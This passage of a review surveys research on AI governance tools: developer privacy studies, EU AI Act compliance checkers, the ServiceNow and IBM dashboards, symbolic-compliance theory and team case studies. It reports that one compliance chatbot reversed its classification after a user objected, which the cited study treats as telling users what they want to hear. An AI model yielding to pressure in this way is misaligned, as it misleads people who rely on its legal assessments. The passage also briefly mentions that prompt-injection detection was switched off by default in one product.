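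The 79 include tasks that people never finished, and only 58 of the 90 solutions worked. But most of the working code had the same privacy problems. Twenty-five developers deleted the user from the live database, but only three properly removed the data from the backups. None of the 13 working email functions checked for consent. Two developers in the chat group wrote a consent check but didn't finish the rest of the function.

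Ignorance of privacy can't explain all of this. In interviews afterwards, 28 of the 30 said that doctors shouldn't have access to all patient data, yet only six had restricted the search properly. Twenty-two mentioned consent for the advertisements. Some may have thought of these problems only because an interviewer asked about privacy, but others noticed them while programming and carried on. Ten said that flaws already in the app weren't their responsibility.

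### Why most developers didn't ask the expert

Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert sent a question, and they produced five of the group's seven fully compliant solutions. The other six produced two out of 18, about the same rate as the developers who had received only the instruction (3 of 29, leaving out one who misunderstood a task). Access to the expert therefore seems to have made no difference to developers who didn't use it. The figures don't prove that the advice helped, because developers who ask about privacy probably care more about it, and one of the four had cleaned the backups before telling the expert.

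Some of the six who stayed silent were unsure what to ask, and one was "kind of afraid of asking too much". Others thought they didn't need help, or wanted to get the program working first. One claimed to have missed the chat, but the screen recording showed this person reading the instructions and clicking in the chat window. Three of the six didn't ask despite having little or no confidence that their solutions complied. Even the developer who used the chat most apologised for bothering the expert.

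Six developers said that at work they would contact an expert or legal team about privacy questions. At least two of them had access to the chat but did not use it.

A comment field or chat window in a governance tool depends on the same initiative from developers, who have to notice a legal problem, put it into words and decide that it is worth someone's time. The tool could instead bring in the privacy officer automatically. For example, when a developer adds a function that emails users, the tool could require the developer to state which users have agreed to receive the emails, and hold the release until the privacy officer has checked the answer. This would take up the officer's time and delay some harmless changes. Horstmann and colleagues didn't test this approach.

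Their results also suggest that it helps to give developers something to reuse. The search task had the most compliant solutions, and five of the six developers who fully solved it used a permission system already in the app. The backups and emails had no such system. A company might therefore get more from a ready-made consent function than from a chat window. The function would have to be correct, because eight developers took the app's existing treatment of privacy as their guide.

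The laboratory setting may have exaggerated the developers' reluctance to ask the expert questions. The expert was a stranger, and the developers had no colleagues to consult and would not work on the product afterward. Ten of them still said they would probably have behaved the same way at work.

Developers might be more willing to ask a machine than a person. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 30 developers a description of a fitness app with ten privacy issues. They spent ten minutes working from their own knowledge, ten using the web and ten using ChatGPT. On average, they added 5.2 issues and remedies from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 from ChatGPT. Some developers pasted in whole answers from ChatGPT, which inflated its average, and its median was 4.5.

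ChatGPT's suggestions were often generic and missed problems specific to the app. The researchers used GPT-4, and current models may well do better. Developers also didn't write down everything they noticed, which a newer model wouldn't necessarily fix. Nineteen discussed the risks of sending data abroad, but only nine listed them. A lawyer reading the lists later couldn't tell that the others had considered these risks.

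### The missing experiment

None of these experiments asked compliance staff to approve or reject an AI system using a dashboard, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, calls for researchers to test the decisions of actual reviewers. Quériaux and colleagues also want a study in which compliance and risk staff make decisions instead of answering reading questions.

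The participants should be lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers from several companies. Each could review 16 invented systems under a written release policy, because without one people could reasonably disagree about the right decision. Half the systems would have a fault that must stop the release under the policy. For example, the test results might belong to an earlier version of the model, or the error rate might be low on average but high for older applicants. A manager might also attest that staff check every rejection when the logs show that they don't.

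The other eight systems should be acceptable, but some should look worrying, for instance because of a red score on a requirement that doesn't matter for that use. Otherwise participants could succeed by rejecting every system with a red score.

A panel of lawyers and engineers would have to agree on the right answers beforehand. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) could supply some of the material. It contains 120 excerpts from technical documentation, each rated by people with legal training for compliance with the AI Act. These ratings are opinions, so the researchers should use only excerpts on which the raters largely agreed.

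Participants would review half the systems with the dashboard and half with whatever their company uses now, such as slides and a written report. Four groups would be enough to balance both the order and the cases:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dashboard, systems 1–8 | Slides, systems 9–16 |
| 2 | Slides, systems 1–8 | Dashboard, systems 9–16 |
| 3 | Dashboard, systems 9–16 | Slides, systems 1–8 |
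| 4 | Slides, systems 9–16 | Dashboard, systems 1–8 |

Each session would contain four faulty systems. If a participant dropped out, the researchers would recruit a replacement for the same group, which would prevent the kind of imbalance that occurred in the VERA study. Balancing the order doesn't require a large budget. *JudgmentLens* (2026) balanced it with 16 participants in a test of software for reading court judgments.

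The researchers should count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Suppose a reviewer with slides rejects three of the four faulty systems and approves two of the four sound ones. With the dashboard, the same reviewer rejects two faulty systems and approves three sound ones. The reviewer makes five correct decisions out of eight both times, but approves one more faulty system with the dashboard. Reviewers should also give their reasons, since they might reject a faulty system because of something harmless.

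If reviewers normally catch half the faulty systems, an experiment would need about 40 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would need more if the dashboard helped some people much more than others. With a larger group, the researchers could also compare versions of the dashboard with and without an overall gauge. They could put an engineer on call to see whether compliance staff are more willing to ask questions than the developers were.

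Participants wouldn't have a launch date to meet or a manager waiting for approval, so they might be stricter than they are at work. A company could test the dashboard under more realistic conditions by using it for a random selection of its actual reviews, much as the bail trial did with defendants. But it would see harm only from the systems reviewers approved, and would never learn whether the rejected ones would have been safe.

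## Inspections of tools on the market

Companies can already use dozens of governance tools. Researchers can inspect these tools by trying them on invented cases and by reading the documentation to find out how they calculate their results. An inspection can reveal a legal duty that a tool omits or a score that misleads, and it doesn't require recruiting compliance officers as study participants.

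### Twelve compliance checkers

For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched for checkers as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and selected 12 that were popular, open to the public and based on the final text of the AI Act. One is from the European Commission, and the others are from companies, non-profits, academics and one hobbyist. A checker from a non-profit had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

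The 12 checkers work in four ways:

| Type | Number | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Each answer determines the next question | Follows the "if this, then that" structure of the Act | Usually stops after finding the risk class |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Every user answers the same questions | Quick to complete | Forces very different systems into the same yes-or-no answers |
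| Chatbot | 2 | The user describes the system or answers questions in a conversation | Easy for people without legal training | The result can depend on the wording or the underlying model |
| Technical analysis | 2 | A program examines test results or documentation | Doesn't rely only on the user's word | Requires technical skill and doesn't determine the risk class |

COMPL-AI, the source of VERA's requirements, is one of the two technical tools.

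Tao and colleagues then wrote six test cases, each for a different part of the Act: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

Reports from one company's "Quick Check" averaged 46 words, while the longest reports averaged 1,023. All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four stated the user's role under the Act. A company that sells CV-screening software has to write the technical documentation, whereas an employer that buys it has to oversee its use. Without the right role, a report may list duties that the company can't perform and omit those it has.

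### What the checkers cover

Ten of the 12 tools cover Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Only four or five tools cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out the main duties for high-risk systems, and none of the six branching questionnaires covers any of these articles. A bank could use almost any of the tools to learn that its loan system is high-risk, but most would not help it judge whether its data, logs and human oversight are good enough.

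Tao and colleagues attribute this gap to the kind of information each article requires. A few questions can be enough to classify a system, but assessing a company's data governance requires evidence about its datasets and procedures. They also point out that a tool designed only to classify systems does not have to assess anything else.

The coverage figures overstate what the chatbots do, because a chatbot can mention nearly any article if the user asks about it. For example, it can mention Article 10 without having examined any data.

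None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a result. A user could therefore get a better result by leaving out an awkward fact, or a worse one by misunderstanding a question. The TÜV Risk Navigator, for example, classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". The Act's ban is much narrower, covering only remote identification by the police and other law enforcement bodies in public places, with exceptions. A company with face recognition at its office entrance would have to answer "none of the practices mentioned" to continue, even though one of the practices described its system. A checker from the company TRAIL ML avoided the problem by including law enforcement and public places in the question.

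Tao and colleagues couldn't measure how often the checkers were wrong because they didn't establish the correct legal answer for every report. Doing so would have required facts that their short cases left out.

### Measuring vague language

Instead, they measured two features of the reports' language. The first is hedging, or wording that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. A program searched each sentence for 213 hedging words and phrases and found at least one in 65% of sentences on average. In collections of scientific writing, the figure is 13% to 23%.

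One report on the general-purpose model warned that "obligations on high risk AI systems may apply directly or indirectly", but didn't explain how the user could find out whether they did. A more useful report would have identified the fact needed to decide this and stated whether the obligations would apply for each possible answer.

However, hedging is sometimes accurate. "This system may be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task" is a fair summary of part of Article 6, but the program would count it as vague, and would count a wrong statement with no hedge as clear. The TÜV tool had the lowest rate of hedging, 34%, and was also the one that misclassified biometric systems.

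Hedging didn't seem to reflect legal difficulty either. Hedges appeared in 73% of sentences in the reports on the minimal-risk spam filter, compared with 49% in those on CV screening. Some of these figures are based on very little text. The "Quick Check" reports averaged about three sentences each, so that tool's 92% rate comes from roughly 20 sentences.

The second measure, keyword loss of specificity, is how often a sentence containing a word such as "must", "should" or "need" doesn't instruct the reader to do anything in particular. Across the reports, this was true of 168 of 220 such sentences, or 76%.

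For example, a report on the online shop's chatbot included the sentence "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2". This states a duty but leaves the shop to work out how to meet it. "Put a notice above the chat window" would be an instruction, but a measure based only on the three words would miss it because it contains none of them.

Neither measure depends on whether the advice is correct. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but the shop in the test case was a deployer. The sentence would have counted as an instruction if it had specified exactly how the shop should carry out this duty, even though the duty may belong to its supplier.

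The 76% figure also overstates how empty the reports are. It falls to 15% if statements of duty count as useful. Most of the sentences had legal content, which might be all a compliance officer needs, but a small company without a lawyer would probably need the instructions as well.

### The chatbot that changed its mind

One of the two chatbots, EU AI Act Insight, is a custom version of ChatGPT with more than 1,000 recorded conversations. In one test, it classified a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk after the user objected.

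Tao and colleagues treat this as an example of a chatbot telling its user what they want to hear, but they also say that the first answer was wrong, so the objection improved the result. A lawyer might reasonably change an opinion after hearing a good argument. But a product manager with a launch date has a reason to object whether or not the answer is right, and this one conversation doesn't show whether the chatbot would also have changed a correct answer.

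The chatbot's answer also depended on the underlying model. Given the same prompt, it wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, and correctly classified the system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Both models are now old, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes. But a company that relies on a chatbot's answer still has to save the conversation and record which model produced it, because an auditor who asks the same question a year later may get a different answer.

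### What ServiceNow's compliance score counts

Large companies tend to keep their compliance records in commercial software. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal work, offers a dashboard called AI Control Tower. The dashboard displays a compliance percentage for the EU AI Act, two American state laws and NIST's risk framework, according to ServiceNow's *Risk and compliance tab in AI Control Tower*.

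The percentage depends on controls, which are safeguards or procedures that a company has committed to, such as keeping logs. For the NIST framework, the score comes from control attestations, according to the documentation. ServiceNow's *Attestations* explains that these are surveys that include requests for evidence. For the AI Act, the software links each chapter to a control objective and calculates a percentage from the controls.

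Staff guides from one customer, the University of Notre Dame, describe the process. *How to Complete a Compliant Attestation* (2025) explains that employees receive a yearly task for each compliance control they are responsible for, in which they confirm that the control is in place and provide evidence. If the control is not in place, *How to Complete a Non-Compliant Attestation* (2025) instructs them to choose "no" from a menu and write a detailed explanation. The guides cover compliance controls in general, not AI controls specifically.

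NajmuddinMohd, a member of ServiceNow's user forum, posted an example with four equally weighted controls. Three were marked compliant and one non-compliant, which gave a score of 75%. Controls still in draft don't count toward the score.

A badly performing model can easily get a high score this way. Suppose a bank has five equally weighted controls for its loan system:

| Control | Attestation | What the bank's records show |
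|---|---|---|
| The team reviews the system's risks every quarter | Yes | At the last review, managers accepted the known error rates |
| The team documents its training data | Yes | The data include few applicants over 60 |
| The system logs every decision | Yes | Nobody has read the logs |
| The team measures error rates by age before each release | Yes | The model wrongly rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants over 60 and 10% of younger ones |
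| Loan officers have had training in overruling the system | No | The course starts next month |

The compliance score is 80%. All the attestations are true, and good evidence could support each one. The fourth control requires the team to measure error rates but sets no limit on them, so even very high error rates meet it. After the course, the score will rise to 100%, although the model will still reject the same applicants. An excellent model could score zero if its team has written nothing down.

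The bank could fix part of this by rewriting the fourth control to include a maximum error rate, and it could also attach an automated test. ServiceNow's *Compliance impact on control requirements* describes tests that can affect whether a control counts as compliant, but a passing test can't override a failed attestation. A failed requirement also stays non-compliant if a manager closes it by accepting the problem instead of fixing it.

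The score may also look more current than it is. According to ServiceNow's *Determining the logic in calculating compliance score*, the software checks every two minutes for changes that affect the score of an entity, such as a department. But at a company that collected attestations once a year, as Notre Dame does, a newly updated score could be based on answers that are months old. A department's score can also include the average of the entities below it, so good results in one team can offset poor results in another.

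Companies can also improve their numbers by leaving systems out. In ServiceNow's AI Risk and Compliance workspace, staff with the "AI steward" role can mark a system as managed or unmanaged. ServiceNow's *Risk & compliance tab* states that the dashboards count only managed systems, though the others remain in the inventory. A company can reasonably exclude an abandoned experiment from its figures, but a board member who sees a score of 95% should ask how many systems it covers.

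### Measured scores next to attested ones

AI Control Tower also has separate scores for quality and safety, which do come from a system's behaviour. The software uses a language model to evaluate the system's interactions automatically. The bank's loan model could therefore have a poor quality score on one screen and a 100% compliance score on another, and both would be correct.

Some recent changes make the measured scores easier to interpret. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* from September 2026 describe a "scoring bias indicator" that shows how many evaluations support each metric and warns when uneven coverage affects the combined score more than users would expect from the chosen weights. This warning might have helped with VERA's Trust Factor, which can rise when a test crashes.

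In a later update, ServiceNow turned off several security checks by default to reduce computing costs. One of these checks detects prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a text to make a model misbehave. The update also set the default sampling rate for the checks to 1%. Customers who upgrade keep their existing choice of checks, but a new customer could see an empty list of incidents because nobody has switched on the detection.

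IBM's watsonx.governance uses questionnaires and measurements for different purposes. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* describes a questionnaire that a company can use to assess an AI system's potential risk and give the system a risk score. IBM's *Completing a risk assessment* gives the steps. Someone answers questions about the planned use, and the software suggests risks from a library based on the answers. The people responsible for those risks then assess each one. The project can't move to the next stage until they have approved every risk or marked it as not applicable.

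A risk score does not measure quality. Software that suggests lunch menus might be useless and still carry little risk, while an excellent cancer test would carry a lot.

The same console displays metrics for quality, fairness and drift (a change in a model's results or data over time), and IBM explains that it alerts users when a metric falls below a threshold. According to IBM's *Evaluation metrics*, small specialised models or a larger model acting as judge can calculate the quality metrics for generated text. When engineers test a new model, the results can also go into the console, where IBM says they "can be used to inform the risk assessment". A company that wants every approval to depend on test results would have to set that rule itself.

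### Earlier warnings about governance tools

The World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, warned about such scores before the AI Act became law. Its report *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed more than 30 tools and related guidance documents from around the world, mostly published by governments and international organisations. The tools included scored questionnaires from Canada and Dubai and testing software from Singapore.

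Of the tools inspected, more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's result. The third is the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring. Programmers had turned its 80% threshold into code, and some tools applied it outside the United States or to decisions unrelated to hiring. These tools left out the rule's qualifications about context, and often any reference to the legal system it came from.

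Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that the review examined 18 tools closely, so the 38% probably represents seven tools. A tool counted even if it only mentioned one of the methods. The figure is therefore a weak estimate of how many governance tools give bad advice. Seven official publications with a questionable method are still worrying, because other organisations are likely to copy them. At least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools had the same problem.

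Kaye and Dixon compared governance scores with credit scores, which some countries have regulated since the 1970s. A person with a bad credit score can often demand a correction, but no comparable procedure exists for disputing the score a governance tool gives an AI system, although a mistake in either could harm an applicant.

The 2023 review focused mostly on tools that used the wrong measurement. Ten of the 12 checkers in the 2026 study have a more basic limitation, because they rely mainly on information from users and don't test the system.

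### "For guidance only"

The companies behind these products can reply that critics expect too much of the tools. A checker helps people find the part of a long law they need to read, and a dashboard keeps a company's records in order. In its documentation, ServiceNow describes its library of laws and frameworks as "solely for informational and guidance purposes" and says that it gives no assurance of compliance.

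The ServiceNow and IBM tools keep useful records. In ServiceNow, an attestation can include evidence, and a failed one creates an issue that someone has to deal with. IBM's tool keeps a history of each questionnaire answer. An auditor who wanted to know what a bank knew about its loan system on the day of approval would learn much more from these records than from a summary slide. The free checkers are less useful for record-keeping because some only display their results on a web page, with no report to download.

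The labels on ServiceNow's dashboard are harder to defend. They include an "overall compliance score" and counts of compliant and non-compliant "authority documents" (laws and frameworks). A manager who sees the EU AI Act counted as compliant will probably conclude that the company obeys it. The disclaimer is in the product documentation, which the manager may never open. "Staff have confirmed 8 of 10 controls; oldest answer 11 months" would describe the same records without implying legal compliance.

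Tao and colleagues found disclaimers for six of the eight questionnaires, either in the report or elsewhere on the website. The other two needed disclaimers more than the rest did. One is called "AI Act Conformity Check", although conformity assessment is the Act's formal procedure for approving a high-risk system. The other, from the company ARQNXS, produces the longest reports and includes a compliance score, which Tao and colleagues warn may be based only on users' own answers.

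A disclaimer might not make much difference anyway. People often use a free checker because they can't afford a lawyer, and advice to consult one doesn't help them interpret the result.

### How staff use the tools

Inspectors know what to enter into a tool (Tao and colleagues worked from prepared fact sheets), but real users may not. A developer at a small company might not know whether the system "profiles" people, and could guess, ask a colleague or give up. The visitor numbers also don't measure what people did with their results. A company might take the report to its lawyer as a list of questions, or file it as proof that it had checked.

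Product documentation has a similar limitation, because it describes what customers can do with the software. One bank might write controls with strict error limits and attach a test to each, while another might accept vague controls and approve everything on the last day of the year, and both could score 90%. Notre Dame's guide requires evidence for every positive answer, but an outsider can't tell whether employees attach a new test report or last year's file.

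Inspections also go out of date quickly. Tao and colleagues inspected the tools in September 2025, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and their paper still gives August 2026 as the date when most remaining obligations apply. A checker that nobody has updated since then could make a company rush to meet the old deadline.

The World Privacy Forum has since begun to study governance tools in use. Kaye (2025) compared how organisations had applied tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*. Kaye concluded that tools need proper assessment before release, but that some faults may appear only once people use them.

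## Case studies: what changes inside a team

One theory predicts that even faultless compliance tools will change little inside a company. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed it by studying how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, and legal scholars have since applied similar ideas to privacy and software. To test whether it holds for AI, researchers have to follow a team after it receives the form or software, and few have done so.

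### How forms can take the place of compliance

Title VII bans discrimination at work but doesn't define it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman argued in 1992 that employers therefore had to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure their compliance. They also had reason to take visible action, because Edelman's earlier study of 52 organisations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), had found that the new laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate.

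Edelman set out the full theory in *Working Law* (2016). Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, summarises it in six stages:

1. A legislature passes a vague law, and some of the rules that develop around it are about procedure.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers decide what the law means for their company, and tend to treat it as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They introduce policies, training, complaints procedures and diversity offices, which other companies copy.
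4. Staff now apply the law through these arrangements and weigh it against business goals such as efficiency.
5. When an employee complains, the company points to its procedures, and the dispute becomes one about procedures instead of discrimination.
6. Judges start to mention such procedures, then treat them as evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the employer didn't discriminate.

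The arrangements are symbolic if they don't affect whom the company hires, promotes or dismisses. A diversity officer might have no power, or a review board might reject every complaint. This can happen without bad faith, because staff may sincerely believe that a complete file means they have obeyed the law. The sixth stage describes what Edelman found some judges doing, not the official rule. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that merely having a complaints procedure doesn't protect an employer.

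Waldman found the same pattern in privacy law. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Waldman also examined an outside assessor's report on Google's privacy programme, which the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, had required. The assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as evidence. A reader who took the report for an independent audit would have been relying largely on Google's attestations, although Waldman had only a redacted copy and the full report may contain more.

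### How software fixes one reading of a law

Kenneth Bamberger's article "Technologies of Compliance" (2010) is about the software that banks use to manage risk. According to Caroline Bradley's review in the legal journal Jotwell, its main argument is that programmers who build such software have to interpret the law, and in doing so turn broad principles into fixed rules. They do this in private, and the bank's managers and regulator may not fully understand the result.

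Suppose a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and a programmer codes this as "at least 90%". A lawyer could previously have argued that 90% was too low for a cancer test and higher than necessary for a menu planner, but now everyone who uses the software sees a green light at 91%. If a court later reads the law differently, every customer will make the same mistake until the vendor changes the code.

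Waldman looked at who does this interpreting in *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, an article for ProMarket. One vendor had 13 employees, none of them lawyers, and claimed its product made it easy to comply with any data law. Almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most of the products covered at most two or three of the GDPR's many requirements. These figures are from the GDPR's early years, and vendors may have hired more lawyers since.

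### The case for forms and records

Other scholars are less pessimistic about compliance routines. Huising (2024), in *Producing Compliance*, describes the offices, experts, procedures and software that organisations develop to keep their operations in line with the rules. *Resisting or Governing Risk*, a paper on professionals and safety regulation, cites research showing that some professionals comply only for show, to protect their independence, but that in other cases new rules do change how they work. Waldman also accepts that a written policy can be a first step towards changing a company's habits.

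If a form has a field for who checks rejected loan applications, whoever fills it in has to name a person or notice that nobody does it. The answer stays on file after the named person leaves. If a manager signs a statement that staff read every rejection, a regulator can compare the statement with the logs. Without the statement, the regulator would have to work out what the manager knew.

These benefits matter only if someone reads the form and can act on it. American law in several fields reduces a company's liability if it has "effective" internal compliance structures, but Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. But workplace inequality can persist for many reasons, so its persistence doesn't prove that the procedures had no effect. A working complaints procedure and a useless one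 can look identical on paper, so to tell them apart a researcher has to see what people do differently because of them.

### A workshop in an AI start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos could do this because Jarvers was the AI governance officer at the company they studied. The start-up makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related jobs. None of its products are high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future products were.

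Jarvers first turned the parts of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements, drawing on earlier work that had included advice from legal scholars. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed the requirements in a 90-minute workshop, without a lawyer. They split into three groups, wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, and suggested what else it could do. Then they placed the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort.

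Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that the participants reacted to the requirements in three ways:

- Shared goals: the requirement called for something the developers already wanted. They had been planning a logging system to help them find errors, and the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs.
- Existing practice: the company already did what the requirement asked. Its chatbot had a name and an icon that suggested AI, and an opening message that warned users about mistakes.
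- Perceived paperwork: the developers saw no benefit to the product. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in this group.

The developers considered requirements that helped users or themselves high impact, and those that mainly helped auditors and regulators low impact. This is a problem for legal and compliance staff, who depend on the documents that the developers valued least. The results also depend heavily on who fills in the chart. A lawyer who had to approve the system would probably have put technical documentation near the top.

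The company's chief technology officer then agreed a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the software the team already used to organise its work. The researchers described three of them in detail, all carried out within eight weeks of the workshop:

| Task | Working time | Change to the software | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a logging system | About 32 hours | The team can now trace each step of the AI's work | Engineers can investigate errors that customers report |
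| Check that users know the chatbot is an AI | About 2 hours | None | A written record of the check |
| Draw diagrams of the system's structure | About 8 hours | None | "Negligible" beyond compliance, according to the developers |

Two developers nearly ran out of time even on the popular task, installing the logging system. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. They finished, and one engineer said of customers' errors, "Now we can trace exactly what happened."

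Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos point out one remaining gap in the logs, which identify the customer's organisation but not the individual who checked a result. However, the Act requires these names only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, so software for training factory workers would not normally need them. A lawyer in the workshop might have spared the team this worry.

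The diagrams met part of one documentation requirement. The team was reluctant to do more because the Act promises small companies a simplified form, which the European Commission had not yet published. Their reluctance was partly reasonable, because they might have to redo the full documentation in a different format.

### How much the workshop changed

Some participants left with a better opinion of regulation. One wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", and another hadn't realised how much the law had in common with the team's own interests. But seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources, so the workshop may have changed how they felt about the work without giving them more time for it.

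The participants also had reason to be polite, because the survey asked for their names and their colleague, whose job was to make governance succeed, would read the answers. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried to limit this problem by bringing in an outside researcher to help run the workshop and take separate notes. Participants could also keep their answers out of the research.

It is harder to know whether the workshop led to the logging system. The developers had already planned to install it, and in the workshop they learned only that it would also help them comply with the Act. The legal requirement may have led the team to prioritize the task, or they might have installed the same software that winter anyway.

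In the plan, the first step for at least eight of the 14 requirements was also to write, draw or update a document, such as a description of existing security measures. These documents might lead to changes later, for example if somebody describing the security measures finds one missing, but eight weeks was too short to tell.

### Adapting a fairness checklist

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what teams would have to do before they could use a general AI fairness checklist (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*). They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Some of the same researchers had designed the checklist earlier at Microsoft. It covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after launch. Teams are meant to use it to look for harms to different groups, and to consider abandoning a system if they can't reduce those harms.

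Participants adapted the checklist to their own projects and drew how their team would use it. They needed to add rules for their field, such as American law on medical records, and remove items that didn't apply. Then they had to turn broad questions into tasks. One participant, who worked on policy and risk, liked a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

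Most thought a product or project manager should adapt the checklist. They were much less sure who should decide that an item was complete, or who could stop a release after a bad result. One wanted an adviser with enough authority to tell the team it had missed something. Another feared that if a compliance officer simply ordered every project to complete the checklist, people would "just do it as busywork".

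Discussing the checklist could be useful in itself. One data science manager said that colleagues often ask whether a model includes race or gender. If the team has already discussed the checklist, the manager can remind them that measuring how the model affects each group requires this information. A lawyer who saw only the list of inputs might take the presence of race as evidence of discrimination.

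Madaio and colleagues therefore suggest leaving some "positive ambiguity" in checklists, so that teams have to discuss what the items mean. Edelman saw ambiguity as letting companies choose a convenient meaning. It can have either effect, depending on who takes part in the discussion and what they want from it. The same data science manager said the checklist was for "people who are engaging in good faith" and didn't know how to persuade a company to do so. A reviewer could at least ask the team to record which items it removed and why.

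A completed checklist can also reassure people too easily. The policy and risk participant said it could give reviewers who join late confidence that some careful work had already happened. This would help if the team had done the work, but they would see the same ticks if it hadn't. Project software could make the problem worse because it usually marks a task as finished once somebody closes it, while a team may need to retest for fairness after every change to the model.

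Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before. The others were mostly imagining what would happen, and the researchers didn't follow any product to see whether it changed. The study is therefore better evidence of the work a checklist creates than of that work's effects.

### Automated checks against a manual audit

A team could avoid some of this work by having software check the requirements before each release. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automated checks for AI systems that generate text. Some run before a new version goes live and can block it, while others monitor the system in use. Each result cites the relevant AI Act article.

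They tried the checks on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field, which they class as high-risk, and on a system that writes marketing texts. A team of lawyers and engineers had also audited both by hand. The auditors found eight problems with the chatbot and four with the marketing system, and the software found all twelve. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged.

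One of the problems shows why a company might want automatic checks. The chatbot answers questions using a collection of 84,000 documents. The company had updated this collection without testing the chatbot again, and over six weeks the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The document describing the system hadn't changed. Paul and Nandy's software detected the first update because it compares a digital fingerprint of the collection with the one on file. This comparison requires no legal judgement, and a quarterly audit could easily miss the update.

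Other checks do require judgement, and Paul and Nandy try to avoid the hidden choices that worried Bamberger. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, for example. Their software calculates the share of attacks that a system must withstand from three numbers, which it stores with their sources:

required rate = the higher of (a) the minimum for the field and (b) the rate the provider claimed, minus the drop it will tolerate

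If the provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 5 points and sets the minimum at 85%, the system must reach 90%. A lawyer can see these numbers and dispute them. But if the provider had claimed only 88%, the system would need to reach 85%, so a modest claim makes the test easier to pass.

The check on human oversight is less transparent. The company's staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. Paul and Nandy write that this was far too few to detect "a 5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. On a day when 5% of answers are bad, reviewing 59 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and reviewing 50 gives a 92% chance. To estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, staff need to review about 370. Paul and Nandy don't say which calculation the software uses, and Article 14 of the Act contains neither. A compliance officer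 who saw only "Article 14: failed" would not know that the result might depend on this choice.

### How independent the comparison is

The perfect match between the software and the auditors is weaker evidence than it seems because Paul and Nandy don't say who the auditors were, whether they finished before the software ran, or whether they had seen its 43 checks. An earlier version of the paper compared the software with documents such as model cards. Reviewers objected that these were never meant to enforce the law, and the researchers then made the manual audit their main comparison.

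The findings give another reason for doubt. Paul and Nandy class the marketing system as limited-risk, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it. But three of its four problems concern Articles 10, 11 and 15, which contain those duties. A lawyer working independently would probably have objected to listing these three problems as breaches. If the auditors listed them too, they may have been working from the researchers' list or from the same reading of the law. Lawyers working separately often disagree, as they did in the PASTA study.

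Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they identified "failures" by their own reading of the Act. They consider three of the twelve problems serious enough for a fine, but two of these concern Articles 9 and 14, which don't apply yet.

The 54-hour saving doesn't account for the time needed to write the checks and prepare the test questions. A company that releases new versions often could make up this time, because it can run the same checks on each version. The paper also doesn't report false alarms. If the software had flagged 30 problems and the auditors had confirmed only eight, it would still have found everything the auditors found.

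In a fairer test, the auditors would work first, without seeing the checks. Other lawyers would then judge all the findings from the auditors and the software, without knowing the source of each.

### When the product changed

Paul and Nandy don't report whether either company fixed the problems, so the logging system is the only software change that any of the three studies followed to completion. The engineers wanted it for their own work, and a manager gave them two days to install it. Nobody needed the diagrams except for compliance, so the developers had no reason of their own to keep them up to date.

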